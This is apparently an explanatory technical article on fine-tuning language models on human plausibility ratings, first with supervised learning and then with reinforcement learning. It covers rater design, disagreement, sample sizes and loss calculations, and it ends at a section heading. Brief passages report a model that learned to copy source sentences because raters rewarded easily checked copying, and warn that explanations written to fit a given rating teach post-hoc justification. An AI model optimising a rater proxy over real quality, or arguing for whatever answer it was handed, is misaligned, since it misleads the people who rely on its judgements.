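# Fine-tuning language models on human plausibility judgements: supervised learning, then reinforcement learning

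## What the method is and what a plausibility judgement measures

A plausibility judgement is a person's rating or choice of how likely or sensible a described situation, outcome or answer is. Fine-tuning on these judgements means taking a language model that already writes fluent text and training it further on judgements from people called raters. Training usually has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), it produces its own answers, each answer is scored, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. Developers created this method for other purposes, mainly to make chat assistants helpful and improve their mathematics, and plausibility data fits it only partly.

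### What each stage changes

A language model takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Repeatedly picking a token and adding it to the text produces writing. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, and call the result a base model. A base model is trained to continue text, so it does not reliably answer questions. In an example from Nathan Lambert's RLHF Book, a textbook on training with human feedback, a base model given the question "What is the capital of France?" continues with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, as if extending a list.

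Suppose a developer wants a model to judge the plausibility of short everyday stories, such as this invented one: "Mia's phone fell down the stairs. It still worked." The model should reply with a number from 1 (implausible) to 5 (plausible).

For SFT, the developer collects demonstrations, which are example answers with or without written reasoning. One might pair Mia's story with the answer "2" and a sentence about cracked screens. Training raises the probability of that answer, token by token. If the demonstration has a 2, probability placed on a 3 raises the loss exactly as much as the same probability placed on a 5, even though 3 is closer to 2.

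RL does not need anyone to write out the right answer. The model produces several replies to the same story, and a formula or another model gives each whole reply a numerical reward. Training then makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. A rating of 3 can earn nearly as much reward as a rating of 2. Lambert stresses that SFT works on the next token, while RL works on the complete response and also shows the model what to avoid.

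SFT usually comes before RL because RL can only strengthen replies that the model already produces now and then. A base model given Mia's story may well continue the story instead of rating it. If none of its replies contains a rating, they all earn the same reward, and training can't favour one over another. After SFT, nearly every reply is a number, so different replies can earn different rewards. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a language model after the base stage, says that SFT "sets the floor RL builds on" and is more than a warm-up.

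RL can also cost less than SFT. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, notes that SFT needs a full written answer for every prompt. RL can instead use a smaller set of human evaluations, or a reward model, which is trained on human judgements to predict the reward of new answers.

### How the two-stage order came about

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI ran an early and influential trial on language models, described in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They took a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, showed raters four possible continuations of a text and asked them to pick the best. They then trained a reward model to predict the picks and ran RL against it, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model (the KL penalty). This worked well for style with little data. After 5,000 comparisons, raters preferred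 the new model's continuations to the original's 86% of the time.

The method worked less well for summaries. Ziegler and colleagues compared RL alone with SFT followed by RL. The combination scored higher on ROUGE, an automatic measure of how much a summary's wording overlaps with a human-written one, but raters preferred the RL-only model by 80% to 20% on Reddit posts and 74% to 26% on news articles. The RL-only model had mostly learned to copy, copying whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles.

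One good reason to like copied sentences is that they are usually true. In a check of 30 summaries of each kind, the copying model was accurate in 26 and 29 cases, against 11 and 20 for the combined model. But raters also preferred the copying model's summaries to ones written by people, 96% and 84% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some raters looked for copying because it is quick to check, and they acknowledged a mismatch between the quality they had wanted and what the raters had evaluated. Raters in this early trial therefore preferred the copying model to the one trained in two stages, but their preferences were a doubtful guide to quality.

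OpenAI's InstructGPT made it standard to do supervised fine-tuning (SFT) before reinforcement learning (RL). For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors and used demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts in the SFT stage. They then trained a reward model on the contractors' rankings of the model's answers to 33,000 prompts, and ran RL on 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. Raters preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model's answers to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had fitted the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than to "human values".

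DeepSeek then tested whether the first stage was necessary. For a model called R1-Zero, it skipped SFT and applied RL directly to a base model. The training rewarded correct final answers in mathematics, coding and logic, and use of a required format. Accuracy on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek argues that human-written answers often leave out the steps of reflection and checking, so a model that starts by imitating them may explore less.

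R1-Zero's reasoning, however, was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese midway. DeepSeek therefore built the released model, R1, in four steps: SFT on a few thousand conversational examples, RL, SFT on a broader mixture, and RL again. After the first SFT step, the model scored 71.7 on a test of following instructions, against 46.6 for R1-Zero, but it did worse on the AIME, at 59.0%. The next round of RL raised the AIME score to 74.0%, and the finished model reached 79.8%.

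R1-Zero is good evidence that SFT is unnecessary in mathematics. It is much weaker evidence that SFT is unnecessary for plausibility judgements, because R1-Zero's reward came from rules and programs that compared answers with known solutions or ran test cases, and no program can check whether Mia's phone plausibly survived. DeepSeek also treated tasks without a reliable reward differently. It had people create supervised data for them and ran RL for only some hundreds of steps.

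As of 2026, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) still comes before reinforcement learning (RL), but training has more stages. *Olmo 3* (2025), a fully open model, goes through SFT, then preference tuning, then RL, though its developers also tried RL straight from the base model. The preference tuning uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. *Rufus-Air* has eight stages, starting with SFT and ending with RL from human feedback, which shapes open-ended qualities that no strict checker can score. Plausibility is one such quality. *Limite 1B* (2026) follows the order less strictly, returning briefly to SFT between RL runs. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company still trains each specialist model by fine-tuning and then RL, but it uses a different method to merge the specialists, in which a single model writes its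 own answers and learns to match the probabilities that the specialists assign to them.

The source of the demonstrations has changed more than the order of the training stages. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the SFT data for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3 has about 2.3 million examples, all written by two other language models. A project that trains on human plausibility judgements goes against this trend and will probably have thousands of items, not millions.

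Developers also describe the role of each training stage differently. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's account of failed and repaired training runs, Verma (2026) says that SFT teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste, and RL with checkable rewards teaches judgement. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes a model for mathematics and search, says that SFT establishes the ways of responding and RL produces the gains in capability. *Limite 1B* gives nearly the opposite account, in which SFT introduces capabilities and RL sharpens them.

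### Plausible, true, acceptable, wanted

A plausibility rater judges whether something could believably happen. For example, if a cashier hands a customer ten pounds too much in change, a rater might find it plausible that the customer notices and keeps it, even if the rater would prefer that the customer return it. InstructGPT's raters instead judged which outputs they preferred, and R1-Zero's reward was based on whether an answer was correct.

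- **Is it plausible?** Most people would probably say yes.
- **Is it true?** That depends on what happened at that till. If this customer in fact handed the money back, the story is false and no less plausible.
- **Is it morally acceptable?** Many of the people who found it plausible would say no.
- **Do people want it?** The customer may and the shop's owner does not. Someone who asks an assistant what to do with the money may be hoping to hear "give it back".

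A model trained on answers to the plausibility question can learn that customers often keep the money, but not whether it should advise anyone to keep it. More ratings of the same kind would not help, because two groups of raters could agree on every rating and still want opposite things.

Plausibility is closest to truth, and researchers sometimes use one as a proxy for the other. In *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)*, Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues (2024) explicitly test whether a model can tell that a scenario makes sense as a proxy for whether it knows facts. In one item, a piano is in front of Ali, and Ali turns left. It is plausible that the piano is now on Ali's right, but not that it is on Ali's left. Plausibility can stand in for truth here because the scenario allows only one correct answer. This works less well for Mia's phone, because a phone that falls down stairs may or may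 not break.

The probabilities a language model already assigns to text are a useful but imperfect substitute for human plausibility ratings. *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (2024) reports a close match between models' probabilities and human plausibility scores. But when the surrounding text made an otherwise ordinary sentence implausible, the probability of the whole sentence did not reliably fall. The probability of a text also depends on things unrelated to the event described, such as how common its words are. And as Ivanova and colleagues point out, people seldom write down what is obvious, so the most ordinary facts can be rare in the training text.

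### Several kinds of data under one name

"Human-plausibility data" is not the name of one dataset. It covers several kinds of record, which differ in what the rater does:

- **Rating on a scale.** Palta, Balepur and colleagues (2024), in *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, used five steps: impossible, technically possible, plausible, likely and very likely. Their example is a falling wine glass, which will very likely break but could bounce if it lands on a trampoline.
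- **Choosing among options.** Social IQa, a set of questions about social situations, offers three answers and records a single one as correct.
- **Ranking.** *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025), a study of how models represent the plausibility of events, draws on a small set of 12 sentences that people had to put in order of likelihood.
- **Rating something nearby.** The same study uses 2,000 sentences that people rated for, among other things, how easy they are to imagine. That is related to plausibility but is not the same question. A dragon is easy to imagine.

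Rating answers and choosing between them can give different results for the same question. Palta and colleagues took 250 questions from two multiple-choice benchmarks, Social IQa and CommonsenseQA, and had five people rate each answer without seeing the alternatives. In 22.4% of the questions, the answer with the highest average rating was not the official one, so a model that always picked the raters' favourite would be marked wrong on those questions. One question is how Ash will feel after retaking a failed test and redeeming themselves. "Proud" averaged 4.8, "relieved" 4.2 and "accomplished" 3.6, but "proud" is not the official answer. Palta and colleagues found that many of the mismatched questions were ambiguous or had answers that did not fit the question, so part of the gap reflects bad questions rather than a real difference between rating and choosing.

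### Ten ratings of one story

Even a single kind of record leaves a choice open. Suppose ten raters score Mia's story from 1 to 5 and give these answers:

1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 5

The most common rating is 1, the median is 2 and the mean is 2.5, and each is a reasonable way to summarise what the same ten people think. The most common rating, or majority label, marks the story as completely implausible and discards the other six ratings, two of which were the top mark. The mean uses all ten ratings but produces a score that nobody gave.

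Even careful raters could have disagreed here. One may have pictured stone steps and another a carpeted flight and a rubber case. Some may have asked themselves whether a phone usually survives such a fall, and others whether it could. A developer can preserve this disagreement by storing the rating distribution, which is the share of raters who gave each answer. Here, 40% answered 1, 20% answered 2, 10% each answered 3 and 4, and 20% answered 5. If five raters had answered 2 and the other five had answered 3, the mean would also have been 2.5, even though the raters would have roughly agreed.

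## Collecting and curating the human judgements

A developer who wants to keep the distribution of ratings has to plan for it before hiring raters, because it can't be recovered from majority labels. Many benchmarks contain only majority labels. In *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024) set out to measure disagreement in ComVE, a widely used collection of plausible and implausible sentences. They found only one official label per sentence and no clear account of where it came from, so they had to collect 10,000 new labels.

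### What to ask

Plausibility comes in degrees, so a rating scale is the natural first choice. *AmbiStory* (Gehring and Roth, 2025) uses one for a collection of short stories in which one word has two possible meanings. In one story, a couple whose garden has run out of fruit go "out for a date". Each rater saw one of the two meanings and scored its plausibility from 1 (inconceivable) to 5 (certain).

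Crowd workers wrote the ambiguous sentences, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the three sentences leading up to each one, and other workers wrote two endings, each meant to favour a different meaning. Each story has three versions, one with each ending and one with none, and raters scored both meanings in every version, which makes six items per story. At least five people rated each item, and Gehring and Roth count 19,701 ratings. The dataset then became a task in the 2026 round of SemEval, a yearly research competition. Sumanathilaka, Micallef and colleagues (2026) report in *SwanNLP at SemEval-2026 Task 5* that this version has 2,322 training items, 600 development items (for choosing settings) and 942 test items.

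People use the numbers on a rating scale differently, so Kejriwal and colleagues tested whether a simpler question helps. Six annotators judged answers to questions about four everyday topics, once on a scale from 1 to 4 and once as true or false. The researchers converted the four-point ratings to two values and compared the spread of the annotators' averages in the two versions. The spread was smaller in the true/false version for three topics, most of all for bad weather, where the standard deviation fell from 0.16 to 0.05, and slightly larger for the fourth. Disagreement about particular questions hardly changed.

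This was a small experiment, and half of the annotators were researchers on the project. The four-point scale was also odd. Its second-lowest mark meant "not sure", so someone with no idea and someone who thought an answer rather poor might both have picked 2. True/false questions probably remove some differences in how strictly annotators judge, but they also remove degrees of plausibility, so a 1 and a 2 for Mia's phone would both become "implausible".

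Nananukul, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *The plausibility machine commonsense (PMC) dataset*, argue that judgements should stay graded and come from several people for each statement, because plausibility is subjective. They used large-scale crowdsourcing to re-rate the statements from the 2020 SemEval task for which ComVE was made.

Paired comparison also avoids the problem of strict and generous raters, since they can still agree on which of two events is more plausible. ComVE's original task used pairs such as "He drinks milk" and "He drinks apple". But comparisons don't show how plausible each event is. It is more plausible that Mia's phone still worked than that it turned into a bird, and less plausible than that its screen cracked, but neither answer shows whether the story deserves a 2 or a 4. Comparisons also multiply quickly, since comparing five outcomes with one another takes ten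 judgements, while rating them takes five.

Multiple-choice questions are quick to answer and easy to score, but those with a single correct answer are poorly suited to measuring plausibility, because marking one option correct doesn't show how plausible the others are. Palta and colleagues needed 5,000 ratings from people in the United States to find the questions whose official answer was not the one raters scored highest. In a follow-up, *Everything is Plausible* (2025), Palta, Rankel and colleagues collected 3,000 more human judgements and found that machine-written arguments for or against an answer shifted the average rating, which is a good reason to show raters only the item.

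A scale with every point described in words is the best of these formats for a model that should give a number from 1 to 5. It also helps to let raters report broken items. AmbiStory's raters could mark a story as nonsensical, and without that option some might have given a 3 because they were confused.

### Whom to ask, and about whose opinion

The choice of raters decides whose sense of plausibility the model learns. Gehring and Roth recruited mostly in the United Kingdom. If an invented story has a family sitting down to dinner at ten o'clock on a Tuesday, raters in Manchester may find it a little odd, while raters in Madrid may not. A model trained only on the Manchester ratings would then learn that the story is odd.

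This would matter less if people mostly shared the same common sense. Mark Whiting and Duncan Watts tested whether they do in *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense* (2024). In their data, 2,046 people each judged 50 claims from a pool of 4,407. They said whether they agreed with each claim and whether they thought most others would.

Whiting and Watts then looked for groups of people who all agreed on the same set of claims. Whiting explained in Knowledge at Wharton's *What Is Common Sense* that they wanted to find what fraction of claims a given fraction of people share. Most of the groups contained few people or few claims, according to *Commonsensicality*, a summary from the researchers' own lab, CSSLab at the University of Pennsylvania. Nobody had judged all 4,407 claims, so the researchers trained a model to predict the missing answers before they searched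 for groups, and the result depends partly on those predictions.

Agreement depended more on the type of claim than on the type of rater. Plain factual statements about the physical world drew the most agreement, while raters' race and political leaning made little difference. Balancing a panel on those two traits may therefore change its ratings less than expected. All the raters lived in the United States, so the study cannot show how much ratings differ between countries.

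Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2026) reanalysed the same ratings, about 23 per claim, in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*. They repeatedly split the raters into two random halves and scored each claim in each half. A claim scored high if people agreed about it and expected others to agree. The correlation between the two halves' scores was only 0.60.

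Part of that gap is real disagreement about what is common sense, and part is chance in how the raters were split, since each half had only about a dozen raters per claim. Correcting for the smaller halves with the standard Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.75 for the full sample. So even with 23 raters, roughly a quarter of the variation in the scores would be noise. Agreeing with a claim is not quite the same as finding an event plausible, but I expect plausibility ratings to be similarly noisy for anything less clear-cut than a falling wine glass.

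Nguyen and colleagues also put the two questions to 35 language models. They scored each model on how often it agreed with the human majority and how often it predicted that majority correctly. Twenty-five scored below the median person, and the best, Mixtral-8x22B, scored above 64.5% of people. When the researchers treated a model's probability of answering "yes" as the share of an imaginary population that would say yes, the best correlation with the human scores was 0.43. Many of the models, such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3, were old by the time the study appeared, so the ranking is of little use for judging current ones.

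These studies ask people both whether they agree with a claim and whether they think others would, and a developer can choose either question. Of 22 people who judged the claim "Experience is imperative to run a country", 19 agreed with it and 21 thought others would. The gap can be much larger on some topics. CSSLab's *How “Common” is Common Sense?* reports that people systematically overestimate how many others share religious beliefs, while their guesses about technical statements are almost exactly right on average. Asking raters what most people would say may reduce the effect of personal quirks, but it adds their mistakes about one another's views, so asking for their own view gives a more accurate record of what the panel thinks.

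Screening also changes who is on the panel. Gehring and Roth required a qualification test, later repeated questions from it, and removed anyone who failed one. Such checks catch people who click without reading, but they can also remove careful readers who disagree with the expected answer. The check questions should therefore test reading and have answers nobody could reasonably dispute.

A cruder filter is to drop people who rated only a few items. Kejriwal and colleagues tried this on their 10,000 ComVE labels, which came from 244 workers. Requiring at least ten labels left 181 workers. Raising the minimum removed a growing share of the data, along with some unusually strict or lenient workers, so the remaining workers' averages were closer together. Disagreement about particular sentences stayed about the same.

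Uneven workloads also give some annotators more influence than others. ComVE let workers label as many sentences as they liked, and the busiest labelled 258, against an average of 41, so that person's habits count for about six times as much as an average worker's. Gehring and Roth instead gave each rater 30 items, and never two versions of the same story, so that rating one version could not influence the rating of another.

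### How many raters per item

Ten raters gave Mia's story an average of 2.5. Ten other people would probably have given a slightly different average. The standard error estimates how far a panel's average typically lies from the average of everyone the panel stands for. It is the standard deviation of the ratings, *s*, divided by the square root of the number of raters, *n*:

standard error = *s* / √*n*

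For Mia's ten ratings, *s* is 1.65. The table shows what happens with smaller and larger panels if that spread stays the same and 20% of people would give the story a 5.

| Raters per item | Standard error of the average | Chance that nobody on the panel answers 5 | Ratings needed for 2,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.74 | 33% | 10,000 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 11% | 20,000 |
| 100 | 0.17 | almost zero | 200,000 |

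With five raters, the range within two standard errors of 2.5 is about 1 to 4, which is most of the scale. With 100, it is about 2.2 to 2.8. A third of five-person panels would also include nobody who finds the story entirely plausible, and a developer could not tell from those panels' results that such people exist.

Majority labels are also less reliable when panels are small. If 60% of people find an event plausible, most members of a five-person panel will judge it implausible 32% of the time, compared with only about 2% of the time for a panel of 100.

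The same arithmetic applies to the mismatches that Palta and colleagues found, because they had only five ratings per answer. If those ratings had about the same spread as AmbiStory's, where the average standard deviation is 0.95, the difference between two answers' averages has a standard error of about 0.6. That is about as large as the gap between "proud" and "relieved" in the question about Ash, so some of the mismatches must be due to chance. But chance does not explain the ambiguous and ill-fitting questions among them. Nguyen and colleagues also cite other audits in which relabelling contradicted up to a quarter of a benchmark's labels.

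ChaosNLI, the best-known dataset with large panels, has 100 raters per item, according to Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), who train on it in *SHALA-LLM*. In its task, natural language inference, raters read two sentences and decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. This is close enough to rating plausibility to be useful, because many of the disagreements come from what people silently assume about the situation. With 100 answers per item, the share of raters choosing each answer is fairly accurate. A true share of 20% has a standard error of 4 percentage points, compared with 18 for five raters.

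With a fixed budget, collecting more ratings per item means having fewer items. For training a model to predict averages, I think it is usually better to have many items with a few ratings each, because random errors partly cancel out when the model learns a pattern across thousands of stories. Five raters are too few to judge well whether a model has matched the distribution for a particular story, so extra raters are most useful for the test items. But giving each of AmbiStory's 942 test items 100 raters would take 94,200 ratings, nearly five times as many as the whole dataset has.

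### Dropping or keeping contested items

Discarding the items on which raters disagreed leaves labels that are easy to defend, but it can remove much of the data. Of the 2,000 ComVE sentences that Kejriwal and colleagues had relabelled, all five workers agreed on 1,249, one dissented on 497, and the vote was 3 to 2 on 254. Keeping only the unanimous sentences would discard 38% of the set. The loss would be larger in AmbiStory, where Sumanathilaka and colleagues used the ratings to class 1,088 of 2,280 training items as ambiguous, 631 as clearly plausible and 561 as clearly implausible.

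Eichel and Schulte im Walde (2024), in *A Dataset for Physical and Abstract Plausibility and Sources of Human Disagreement*, found that raters disagree more about implausible events than about plausible ones. Keeping only the items raters agree on would therefore tend to remove a disproportionate share of implausible events, which a model needs to see to learn to recognise them.

Keeping only the unanimous sentences would also make a test easier. Kejriwal and colleagues ran ChatGPT on 100 sentences from each of their three groups. It matched the workers' majority on 95% of the unanimous sentences, 90% of those with one dissenter and 70% of those with a 3–2 split. A developer who tested only on unanimous sentences would miss the lower agreement on the other two groups.

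Some contested items should be removed. The AmbiStory word with the widest spread of ratings was "identities". Its dictionary definitions were abstract and mathematical, and Gehring and Roth suspect that they confused people. Other disagreements seem to reflect how people read. When a story described hotel blankets as "pretty lousy", every rater gave "very bad" a 5 and "infested with lice" a 2 or a 3. The second meaning is rare, and people differed on whether it was worth considering.

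Missing context doesn't always explain why raters disagree. Gehring and Roth expected raters to agree more once a story had an ending, but found no significant difference in the spread of ratings between stories with and without endings.

I would drop an item only for a specific fault, such as a confusing definition or a missing word, and keep the rest with their full distributions of ratings. If money allows, I would send contested items to more raters before deciding whether to drop them. Unanimous items are also less certain than they look. If 80% of people find an event plausible, five raters will all call it plausible about a third of the time.

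### Wording cues and balance

A model can learn to judge plausibility correctly from cues that have nothing to do with plausibility. "He drinks apple" is implausible, but it is also missing an article, so a model could rate it low for its grammar alone. The risk is greatest when the implausible items are written differently from the plausible ones, whether by people or programs. Eichel and Schulte im Walde, for instance, took natural sentences from Wikipedia and altered them automatically to generate the implausible events.

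One way to check for cues to the ratings is to train a small model on only part of each item, such as the ending without the story. If the model still predicts the ratings well, that part probably contains a cue. A better protection is to write items in pairs that differ by a word or two. In a classic example from the Winograd Schema Challenge, a trophy does not fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big, and "it" refers to the trophy. Replacing "big" with "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase. A model cannot work out the answer from the shared words alone, because they are the same in both versions.

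AmbiStory's alternative endings do something similar and also reveal when models react to keywords. In one story, a performer waits for his cue in front of a large audience, and the ending mentions snooker. Human raters gave the billiards meaning of "cue" an average of 2.8. GPT-4o gave it a 4 and DeepSeek-V3 a 5.

But removing every item that a model can solve from surface cues would also remove some that are easy because the event is ordinary and the words correctly indicate it. A dataset without those items would teach a distorted picture of everyday life. AmbiStory carries a different risk because GPT-4o helped write it. Gehring and Roth warn that the stories may contain stylistic habits of language models. Filtering individual items would not remove those habits.

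Balancing the dataset keeps the model from learning another shortcut. If 90% of the items are plausible, a model that always answers "plausible" is right 90% of the time. Developers can collect roughly equal numbers of items at each level of plausibility. For multiple choice, they can also shuffle the options and make sure the correct one isn't regularly the longest. They should check the balance after the ratings come in, because Eichel and Schulte im Walde found that raters lean towards calling things plausible, so items written as implausible may not be rated that way.

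Most events that people describe to one another are plausible, so a model trained on equal numbers of plausible and implausible events may judge too many events implausible. It is safer to balance the training data and keep a second test set with the proportions expected in use.

### Near-duplicates and separate items for each stage

The six AmbiStory items built on one story share most of their text. If four were in the training set and two in the test set, a model could do well on the test by memorizing the story. Gehring and Roth prevented this by keeping all the items for a given ambiguous word in the same set. Deleting the near-duplicates would also have worked, but it would have removed the contrast between endings, which is the most instructive part of the data. Their split leaves the training set without examples of the test words, but it lets the test measure whether a model can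 handle words it has not trained on.

A project with its own data should likewise split it by scenario, keeping close variants together in either the training set or the test set. An item about Mia's phone on the stairs is nearly the same as one about Tom's tablet on the stairs, even though they share few words. It may also be worth reserving some raters for the test set, since a model can learn the habits of a particular panel and then appear to predict people's judgements in general.

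SFT and RL need separate items because a model may memorise the answers to its demonstrations during SFT. If RL then uses the same stories, most of the sampled replies may be identical and earn the same reward, which leaves little to reinforce. High rewards on those stories would also mostly reflect memorisation. Using different stories for RL avoids both problems but leaves less training data for each stage. AmbiStory's 2,322 training items come from only 387 story setups, so an even split would leave fewer than 200 setups per stage.

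Sumanathilaka and colleagues ran short of unused items. They had used the training set to fine-tune small models and to supply examples for larger ones, so only the 600 development items were left for training a further model to combine all the predictions. They had to rotate through those items, training on some and checking on the others. A developer who expects to train a reward model, compare several versions and test the winner should set aside items for each step at the start, and use the final test set only at the end.

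## Running the two training stages

The SFT and RL calculations for Mia's story and its ten ratings are small enough to work through by hand. SFT can train the model to reproduce the ten ratings in their true proportions, while RL in its usual form pushes the model towards whichever answer scores best.

### The loss in supervised fine-tuning

Training in the SFT stage tries to make a number called the loss as small as possible. For a prompt *x* (the instructions and the story) and a demonstration *y* made up of tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, the formula is

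loss = −Σ log π(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

Here π is the policy, which is the model treated as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer. The sum runs over the tokens of the answer, and tokens that the model gave a lower probability add more to the loss. If the demonstration is the single token "2" and the model gave it a probability of 20%, the loss is −ln 0.2, or 1.61 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). At 90%, the loss would be 0.11 nats.

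The loss leaves out the prompt's tokens. According to the RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter, developers mask them so that the model learns to produce responses rather than predict what users will ask. The model still receives the story as input, but it isn't trained to predict the story's words. Masking matters more than usual for plausibility data. Mia's story has nine words and its rating is one token, so without masking nearly all of the loss would come from the story. A balanced dataset also contains many implausible events, which the model would learn to write if it were trained on the stories too.

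Now suppose the developer turns each of the ten ratings into its own demonstration, so that Mia's story appears ten times with the answers 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 5. No set of probabilities makes all ten likely at once. If the model gives the answer 1 a probability of *q*₁, the answer 2 a probability of *q*₂ and so on, the average loss is

−(0.4 ln *q*₁ + 0.2 ln *q*₂ + 0.1 ln *q*₃ + 0.1 ln *q*₄ + 0.2 ln *q*₅)

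This average is the sum of the entropy of the ratings and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The entropy depends only on how much the raters disagreed, so training cannot change it. The divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from the raters' shares. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two match exactly. The loss is therefore lowest when the model assigns the five answers 40%, 20%, 10%, 10% and 20%, where it equals the entropy, 1.47 nats. Assigning 20% to each answer gives a loss of 1.61 nats.

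If the developer keeps only the majority label, the loss is −ln *q*₁, which falls to zero as the model's probability for the answer 1 approaches 100%. A model that puts 96% on the answer 1 and 1% on each of the others has a loss of only 0.04 on its training label. Its average loss on the ten actual ratings is 2.78, far worse than giving every answer equal probability.

The two models can look identical in use. If the software always picks the most probable answer, both reply 1 to Mia's story. The difference is visible only in their probabilities or in a large number of sampled replies.

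Written reasoning complicates this. If a demonstration has 40 tokens of explanation before the rating "2", then 40 of the 41 tokens in the loss belong to the explanation. The rating also depends on the explanation before it. After a sentence about cracked screens, a 2 is nearly certain, so the model's uncertainty shifts to which explanation it starts. A developer then has to sample many replies and count the final ratings to recover a rating distribution. Putting the rating first avoids this problem, but then the reasoning can't inform the rating.

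Ten different answers to one story would count as a fault in most training data. In *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested converged models on the examples they had been trained on. They rewrote each example as a multiple-choice question, asked it several times and called the example unlearned if the model was right less than a fifth of the time. About 15% of examples were unlearned, and one of the five causes they name is similar examples with contradictory labels. They ask another language model which of the two labels is wrong and delete it, or keep the two examples in separate training batches if both labels are acceptable. This raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on mixed data from 82.3% to 85.1%.

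That is sensible for factual questions, but with plausibility ratings, the deletions would remove the disagreement the developer paid to collect. The test would also be misleading. A model that had learned Mia's ratings perfectly would answer 3 only 10% of the time, so the demonstrations with a 3 and a 4 would count as unlearned.

### Where demonstrations come from

The ratings have to come from people, because the model is supposed to learn people's judgement, but the reasoning that precedes each rating usually comes from elsewhere. The RLHF Book reports that sets of about 10,000 human-written examples were state of the art soon after ChatGPT's release, and that large machine-written sets now work best on most tasks.

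A rater who explains a rating of 2 can at least report what led to it, such as having pictured stone steps. But choosing a number takes a few seconds and writing a useful sentence takes much longer, so collecting explanations from people is realistic for a few hundred items and expensive for tens of thousands.

An unaided model can write any number of explanations, but it also generates the rating that each one leads to. For example, GPT-4o rated the billiards meaning of "cue" too highly, and a demonstration built on that rating would teach the mistake along with a fluent argument for it.

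A small model can also struggle to imitate a large model's long reasoning when steps are missing. In *Learning What to Learn*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) worked on this problem in mathematics, with models of 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. They had a stronger model score each step for how much the answer depended on it and how abruptly it followed from the last, and they measured how low a probability the small model gave it. Depending on the scores, they kept the step, expanded it, shortened it, dropped it or rewrote it in an easier form. A one-sentence explanation about a phone hardly needs this treatment, but a page of reasoning about a contested story might.

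He and colleagues also sort problems by difficulty, sampling 64 answers to each and counting how many are right. This method would not work well for ratings. A model that matched the raters perfectly would give Mia's story the majority label 40% of the time, so the story would be classed as "medium" even though the model had nothing left to learn about it.

Telling the model the right rating before it explains ensures that the explanation supports that rating, but the model is then justifying a number it did not choose. It will argue that no phone survives a fall down a staircase if told the answer is 1, and that phones are tougher than people think if told it is 5. Both arguments may read well, and training on them may teach a model to pick a number and then defend it. The method still has one use for contested stories, because it can supply reasoning for ratings that the model would never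 have given by itself.

The remaining source is the model's own answers, with the bad ones filtered out. Park, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PRAGREST*, used it to teach text-only models to work out what speakers imply. In one test item, Mary says of the town she has moved to, "This town is a chimney", and the model has to see that she finds it dirty. The training data contains no human labels, so the study is evidence about the procedure and not about learning from raters. For a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, it went as follows:

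1. The model wrote 6,000 short situations, each with a question and a reference answer, from 1,000 topics and six kinds of implied meaning.
2. An untrained copy of the model judged whether each item was sound. Park and colleagues took its probability of "yes" minus its probability of "no" and kept the better half, 3,000 items.
3. The model answered the items with the help of a long instruction, which told it to compare what the speaker said with what the speaker would have said if they had meant something else.
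4. The untrained copy compared each answer with the reference answer. Answers passed if the "yes" probability exceeded the "no" probability by more than 0.8, and 2,816 did.
5. Park and colleagues deleted the long instruction from the prompts and trained the model on 2,759 of the answers, holding back 57 for checking.

Deleting the instruction makes the procedure more than copying, because the model has to produce from the question alone the kind of reasoning it previously produced only with the instruction's help.

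The filter is only as accurate as the judge. Park and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with their own on 100 answers, and the two agreed on 80. The reported rates imply that the judge passed 50 of the 100 and that people rejected 11 of those. At the same error rate, roughly 600 of the 2,759 training demonstrations would be wrong. The true number may well be smaller, because the checked sample was probably harder than the training set. The judge passed only half of the sample but passed answers to most of the 3,000 training items. Park and colleagues also counted an answer as incorrect if either of them had skipped it.

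This filter would do damage if it were applied to plausibility without changes. A judge that compares each reply with the majority label would pass only the replies that gave Mia's phone a 1, so SFT on them would be SFT on the majority label. A developer can instead match the raters' proportions by sampling many replies to the story and keeping four that end in 1, two in 2, one in 3, one in 4 and two in 5. The kept replies would be in the model's own words, with ratings distributed like the raters'. If the model never gives the story a 5, the developer can give it that answer when generating those two replies.

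### When to stop supervised training

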